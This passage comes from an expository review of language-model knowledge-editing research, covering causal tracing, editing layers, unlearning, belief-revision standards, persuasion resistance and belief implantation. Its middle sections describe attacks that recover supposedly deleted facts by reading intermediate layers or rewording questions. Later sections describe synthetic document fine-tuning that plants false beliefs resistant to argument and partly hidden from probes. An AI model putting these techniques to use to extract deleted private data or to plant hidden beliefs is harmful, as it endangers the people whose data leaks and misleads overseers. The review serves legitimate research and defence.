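The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for questions from zsRE, for other measures of success, for different numbers of restored layers, and for a method of locating facts that sets representations to zero instead of restoring them. To test whether the result arose only because each fact is spread across every layer, Hase and colleagues checked 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME. They cautioned that all their tests used short English prompts about simple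 facts, and that models larger than GPT-J might behave differently.

### How an edit can work elsewhere

Hase and colleagues write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They suggest that an edit at one layer can override a fact stored in others. Each layer adds information to the residual stream, so what the model recalls about the Space Needle builds up gradually. A strong enough addition at one layer may outweigh what five or ten others contribute.

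Hase and colleagues found it puzzling that a new fact can enter at so many layers, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. They cited a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that swapping a transformer's layers arbitrarily does great damage. Meng and colleagues, who had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, had cited the same study for the claim that changing the order of layers makes little difference. Hase and colleagues left the puzzle to future work.

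Hase and his coauthors concluded that tracing and editing are different problems. Causal Tracing estimates which representations carry information about a fact, while editing requires finding where a change will best alter the model's answer. Causal Tracing's estimates can still be correct. The method helped reveal the role of the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it edits there. The 2023 result counts only against using tracing to decide which MLP layer to edit.

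It also casts doubt on the common practice of checking claims about location by editing the suspected place and seeing whether the behavior changes. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested that practice on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used an earlier method to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers. Adjusting those heads made the answers more truthful, while the same kind of adjustment to 16 random heads had much less effect.

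Wang and Veitch weakened this seemingly good evidence for the location by searching for the best possible adjustment at each set of heads. Random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were just as effective alone. A successful edit shows that someone can control the behavior from a certain place, but it is little or no evidence that the model encodes the behavior there.

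Researchers still use Causal Tracing to choose layers, as in *Moir* (2026), but most recent evidence supports Hase's doubts. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris pointed to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The best layers to edit overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so they chose layers by trying edits.

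Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing methods usually don't need a separate location for each fact. In three models, the largest of them Gemma3-12B, editing one fixed layer worked nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact. On the dataset where the fixed layer did worst, editing it still produced the new answer with 83% accuracy in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Gemma3-12B, compared with 69% and 68% for layers chosen by Causal Tracing. This fits the 2023 finding that editing success depends heavily on the choice of layer but not on the trace of the individual fact.

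*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for models that process speech. Edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. The study relied on average effects, as Meng and colleagues did, so it doesn't show that tracing helps with individual facts.

### Recovering deleted facts

If an edit in one part of the network can override a fact stored in another, the original fact may survive the edit. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether this happens. They were concerned with private data and dangerous knowledge, but used ordinary facts as stand-ins. They used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-J so that it gave a meaningless reply instead of the correct answer, then tried to recover the answer.

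They counted an attack as successful if the answer was among a small number of candidates, usually 20. Someone looking for a phone number could try all 20, and a person who had asked a company to delete their address would not want it to appear even on a list of 20.

Some attacks required access to the model's internals to read the words it favors at intermediate layers, where a deleted answer often appears before disappearing at the final layer. Another attack required only the ability to ask the model questions. It reworded the question, since edits do not carry over to every rewording. The internal attacks recovered up to 38% of CounterFact facts deleted with ROME, and the rewording attack recovered up to 29%. In the worst case, an internal attack recovered 89% of zsRE facts deleted with MEMIT.

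Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since a list of 20 plausible countries will sometimes include the right one. Luck is a less likely explanation for the 18% that one internal attack recovered with a single guess.

Patil and colleagues found no defense that worked against every attack. The best one extended the edit to the intermediate layers, making the model's predictions there as uncertain as possible. With ROME on zsRE, it cut the success rate of one internal attack from 59% to 2%, but with MEMIT the same attack still worked 38% of the time. The defense did little against rewording, which recovered 28% of the facts on CounterFact and 19% on zsRE. Including paraphrases in the edit did not stop attacks that used new paraphrases, unless the edit was so aggressive that accuracy on similar facts fell by about 28 points.

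### Whether better localization helps with deletion

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localization can help if researchers look for the components that look up a fact. Causal Tracing instead finds the components with the largest effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that many of these only extract and format a fact the model has already looked up, so editing them would hide the fact without removing it. They therefore edited the MLP layers that perform the lookup.

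For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they found those layers by training simple classifiers to predict the sport from the model's representations. They chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest, then fine-tuned only those layers so that the model would name a different sport. They did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Guo and colleagues' results agree with Hase's about Causal Tracing and similar methods, which often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers were harder to undo. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true answers for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits based on Causal Tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

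The two studies are compatible because Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the new answer appears, while Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old one comes back. Where an edit is made may matter little for changing an answer but much more for removing the old one. However, the retraining comparison rests on a single task, because in the other tasks the facts were either too easy or too hard to relearn, wherever the edit was made.

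Other work on unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a trained model, is less encouraging. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* and rejected the assumption that removing knowledge depends on finding and changing specific parameters. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model worked as well as changing targeted ones.

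The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows where their facts are stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore planted facts in known places. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and let the data about each group of people affect only its own randomly chosen 5% of most of the model's weights. They then tried to remove some of the details with three existing unlearning methods, and checked whether the methods had changed the weights where those details were planted.

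Their score is the probability that a method's changes rank a weight that holds the planted data above one that does not, so guessing would score 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though it had largely stopped the model from giving the addresses. A simple method that was given the true location scored 0.915. With this method, the model also leaked the fewest addresses after further training on other people's details, although the best existing method did equally well on numerical data such as phone numbers.

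Accurate localization can therefore make deletion more durable when the knowledge has a definite location. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store knowledge this way, and suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights during training. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) offers some support for arranging knowledge in advance. The researchers kept the data and three unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. In models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate, the targeted knowledge could be removed with less damage to the rest.

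## 2024 to 2026: judging edits by the standard of rational belief revision

The 2021 tests relied on each edit having known right answers. For example, a model edited to say that a viper is a vertebrate should also say that a viper has a brain. But for many facts, nobody can say what the right answers are. In *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers had never properly defined what a good edit would do.

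Philosophers have worked for decades on belief revision, the question of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The classical theory, AGM, treats belief as all or nothing. Under AGM, an agent whose old beliefs conflict with new information should give up the old beliefs that explain least, but philosophers have not agreed on how to identify them. Bayesian theories instead use credences, or degrees of belief, and Hase and his coauthors took these theories as their gold standard. The usual argument for them is that Bayesian agents can systematically beat other agents at prediction games, such as betting on future events.

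The first version of the paper lists 12 open problems, and the version published in the journal TMLR lists 13. They concern how to define the task, how to build tests for it, and whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

### What a model should conclude from a new fact

The right response to a new fact depends on what one already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black, which sounds absurd. One resolution is that the apple is evidence, but its strength depends on how many objects remain unseen. If every raven so far has been black and only one object is left, finding that it's an apple proves that all ravens are black, but if billions are left, the apple adds almost no support.

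Two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if their other beliefs differ. A strange answer from an edited model may therefore result from a faulty edit or from a sensible inference based on something else the model believes. An evaluator can't tell which without checking those other beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had done so.

Some facts also leave several possibilities open. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1979 that we consider the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it's hard to say whether an American Trudeau is a bigger departure than a Canadian Obama. An evaluator therefore has no correct value to use when scoring the model's new credence that Obama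 is American. A Bayesian agent that started with a credence in every combination of nationalities could calculate that value, so the difficulty depends partly on background beliefs.

Editing also has two conflicting aims. Developers want a corrigible model, one that accepts any change they make, even to its most basic beliefs. Testing this would require installing beliefs whose consequences nobody can work out. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. But a public chatbot should also resist falsehoods from users and attempts by attackers to fine-tune away its safety training. A typical edit request contains only a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in", and an answer, "London". An evaluator can't tell whether the model should accept the edit without knowing who is asking, or on what evidence.

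Working out the consequences of a new belief takes computation, so a sensible agent stops at some point to pursue its other goals. Hase and colleagues knew of no comparison that gave each editing method the same amount of computation.

The remaining problems in this group concern the test questions. Someone who learns that a new species is a vertebrate should change their estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but experts may disagree about how much, and averaging their answers hides the disagreement. Some benchmark claims, such as "half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck", are too vague to be clearly true or false. Few benchmarks test whether an edit can correct a model's error, as the 2021 tests did. Such tests are becoming harder to build because strong models make their errors on hard questions, and reliable answers to those questions are expensive to collect.

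### Whose beliefs an edit changes

If a pretrained model only simulates the many people who wrote its training text, an edit about the Space Needle might change what the model attributes to one kind of writer, and the old answer could return when a prompt suggests another kind. Nobody knows how much of this problem later training for truthfulness removes. An edit may fail to carry over to other questions because of the editing method, the model's general inconsistency, or its imitation of inconsistent text.

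Some researchers regard language models as databases, so that any contradictions are the fault of the people who built them. Even a model with its own beliefs may lack a way of revising them that an editor could trigger. A few training steps on one sentence look much like more next-token prediction, and pretraining on a fixed body of text never requires a model to revise its beliefs as the world changes. Hase and colleagues consider it a hopeful sign that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved reliable.

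Credences are also hard to edit because a model can express them either through the probability it assigns to an answer or in words. When asked for Beyoncé's latest album, it might assign a probability of 80% to "Cowboy Carter", or 100% to "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". If a developer wants the model to be 95% confident, raising the title's probability to 95% may not change the confidence the model expresses in words. Raising the probability of a hedged sentence to 100% also raises the title's to 100%, so anyone reading the token probabilities would conclude that the model had no doubt. Hase and colleagues could not say which form of expression reflects a chatbot's actual credence. Training on human ratings encourages models to put their uncertainty into words, or to leave it out, and can make their token probabilities less accurate.

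### An invented world with known answers

Hase and colleagues responded by building a world simple enough that they could calculate the right answers. They took names and facts from Wikidata, an online database, and linked ten relations in five pairs so that, for example, where people studied affected their likely occupation. For each fact they generated ten short sentences, such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". At least six gave the main answer and the others could give a different one, which allowed for degrees of belief. They also generated sentences that labeled claims true or false, or combined them using "and", "or" and "not".

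The resulting corpus had 204 million tokens and covered 100,000 facts. Hase and colleagues trained an 83-million-parameter model on it from scratch, and the model memorized more than 90% of the facts. They also fitted a Bayesian agent to the same corpus, which learns mainly by counting:

p(o | s, r) = (1 + n(o)) / (sum of 1 + n over all objects)

Here n(o) is the number of sentences that give object o for subject s and relation r. The added 1 represents the agent's prior, which makes all objects equally likely before the agent has read anything.

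In an example with invented numbers, there are only three schools, and the corpus places Arthur Green at the first 8 times, at the second once and at the third never. The agent's credences are 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12. An edit that moves Green to the third school counts as a batch of new sentences. Hase and colleagues set the batch size to either 1,000 or the smallest number that raises the credence in the third school to at least 0.95. Here that smallest number is 208, since (1 + 208) / (12 + 208) = 209/220 = 0.95.

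The agent then works out what follows for Green's occupation by averaging over the schools:

p(job | s) = sum over schools of p(job | school) × p(school | s)

If 80% of people from the first school are architects, 50% from the second and 10% from the third, the edit lowers the agent's credence that Green is an architect from 0.69 to 0.13. A language model that revised its beliefs in the same way would stop predicting that Green is an architect, even though the edit was not about his job.

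A belief based on more observations should also be harder for later evidence to change. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives a formula for this, using a belief about how often a coin lands heads. After m new observations, an ideal agent gives its old estimate a weight of (w + n) / (w + n + m), where n is the number of earlier observations and w is the strength of the prior. If w is 2 and m is 10, the old estimate gets 50% of the weight when it is based on 8 observations, and 91% when it is based on 98. An edit that only sets the right credence does not specify how much later evidence should change it.

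### What the edited model failed to infer

Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test cases and edited the model with a form of fine-tuning that makes a rank-one change to MLP weight matrices. Other researchers had found this kind of fine-tuning competitive with ROME. In the table, a downstream fact is one that depends on the edited fact, as a person's occupation depends on their school. Accuracy is how often the model agrees with the Bayesian agent's top answer, and the error is the average distance between the model's probability and the agent's.

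| Measure | All edits, before | All edits, after | Edits that should change a downstream answer, before | Edits that should change a downstream answer, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, edited sentence | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy, downstream fact | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| Accuracy, same relation for another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Error in probability, edited sentence | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
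| Error in probability, downstream fact | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The edits succeeded on the edited sentence itself and did little damage to facts about other subjects. But when the Bayesian agent changed its answer about a downstream fact, the language model almost never reached the new answer. In one case, Hase and colleagues changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The agent then expected Coates to be a politician instead of a Hollywood producer, but the model did not make the same change. The model also did not come to accept the statement that the edited sentence "is true".

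They acknowledge that this was a small model, and it had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean even before the edits, so its logical failures afterwards are weak evidence about the effects of editing. They also tried only one editing method and one Bayesian agent.

The choice of agent may matter a lot. Under the formula above, the agent's view of Coates's occupation depends only on the likely schools and on what people from those schools tend to do. The agent uses sentences about Coates's own occupation only as evidence of those general tendencies. A person who had read several times that Coates was a producer might reasonably still believe it after learning that Coates went to a different school. The 1% therefore shows that the model did not reason as this agent does, but not that it was irrational.

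### Whether to rely on editing at all

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, had already advised against relying on editing to keep models accurate. They doubt that a language model is a store of facts, since a model trained to continue text ought to repeat popular mistakes. They also argue that facts are too numerous and change too quickly for editing to keep up. Wikidata had more than 107 million notable items in October 2023. Choosing which facts to edit, they add, would introduce bias.

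Pinter and Elhadad also see a problem with the consequences of edits. If someone adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Keeping beliefs consistent is computationally hard even for systems built on explicit logic, so they expect editing to do it only approximately. They prefer retrieval, in which the model looks up facts in an external collection that people can correct like any database, and would reserve editing for uses such as studying how models work. They concede that models sometimes ignore retrieved facts and answer from outdated training.

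Hase and colleagues share many of these doubts but consider editing necessary. They want developers to be able to control a model's individual beliefs, eventually including beliefs about moral values and which goals are worth pursuing. Perfect consistency is hard to achieve, but that doesn't refute their position, since no agent, human or artificial, should spend unlimited effort on it.

Retrieval seems better than editing for keeping up with the news, because a correction takes effect at once and the source is visible. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) also gives the lack of a theory of rational revision for edits as a reason to keep a system's beliefs in an external store that people can audit. The safety case for editing is strongest for removing dangerous knowledge from a model's weights, which a database can't do, although the 2023 work on recovering deleted facts showed that existing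 methods were unreliable.

### When a model should accept a correction

A model that reads retrieved text or talks to users still has to decide what to believe. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to do this better. They had two small models argue about trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, so each conversation branched into a tree. A reply scored one point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all replies that followed from it. A reply that rejected a wrong answer could therefore score well if it led to correct answers later.

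They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should hold firm and where it should give way. For comparison, they trained other models on only one kind of case. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B on conversations where half of the challenges were right and half were wrong:

| Training | Keeps a correct answer | Adopts a correction | Overall |
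| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The model given balanced training stayed at about 73%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that they could predict with 96% accuracy whether a smaller model with balanced training would change its answer, using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. A rational agent would use its background beliefs in roughly this way. But this also means that a model that is confidently wrong will tend to reject the correction it needs, and the researchers warn that the training could make models stubborn. They make no claim about whether a persuaded model has changed its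 belief or is only going along with the other speaker.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish real changes of belief from superficial ones. Drawing on philosophical work, including Hase's, they set three criteria for what they call belief depth. The model should use the new fact in tasks only indirectly related to it, stick to it under scrutiny and argument, and represent it internally as it represents other truths.

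They implanted 24 false facts, usually in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20; AlphaEdit, which, like ROME, makes targeted changes to weights; and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). For SDF, they wrote a description of a world in which the false fact was true, with background and consequences. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and they fine-tuned the target model on these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

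One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether models would apply it in related tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked them to write smart-oven software or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted and SDF models both used the false temperature, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The prompted models often gave up the false fact when another model argued against it. SDF models usually kept it, even when told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false. Letting models reason for up to about 1,200 tokens made no consistent difference.

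SDF did worse with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text.

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's representations. Ordinary probes classified most facts implanted by either prompting or SDF as true. Since models readily abandoned the facts implanted by prompting, passing such a probe is poor evidence of firm belief. A stricter probe, also trained on other implanted facts, detected most of the false ones. It missed only the most plausible SDF facts, which concerned events shortly before or after the end of the model's training data. Detecting a fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents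 used more words of surprise than normal text and the probe may have picked up on that.

SDF avoids some of the problems on Hase's list by supplying the missing context. The researchers choose one possible world and write down much of what follows from the new fact, so they do part of the belief revision for the model. The bakery budgets suggest that the model does some of it too. But the tests only measure which of two claims an answer favors, so they don't show whether the model's credences are right. Using 40,000 documents for one fact also takes a lot of computation. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because its input was a long description broken into single-sentence claims.

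It is also still unclear whether an edit changes the model's own belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that after SDF a model may be playing a role, or may hold the implanted belief only in some contexts, and that checking for this is no easier than checking any other belief.

### Edits in more realistic use

Even the basic success rates of targeted editors are lower under realistic conditions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues found that single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on ordinary question answering, compared with the 96.8% that earlier work had reported. The main cause of the gap was the earlier use of teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct preceding tokens as the model predicts each token of the answer, so a model that would have gone wrong at the first word can still score well.

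Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested whether an edited model would also choose its new answer over the old one in a multiple-choice question. They made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with each of three recent editors. After edits with RLEdit, the model produced the new answer 72.5% of the time without teacher forcing but chose it only 41.9% of the time, not much more than the unedited model's 33.7%. AlphaEdit did better on both measures, at 78.0% and 79.4%. But when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new one only 5.9% of the time.

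AlphaEdit did well with short facts in multiple-choice questions but badly with the detailed stories that Slocum and colleagues used. More generally, *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, by Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, found that the ranking of editors changes with the metric, the evaluation method and the number of facts edited at once.

Gu and colleagues also changed the same facts repeatedly. They installed the correct answers, replaced them with false ones, then put the correct ones back. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the correct answer 79.4% of the time after the first round but only 56.8% after the third.
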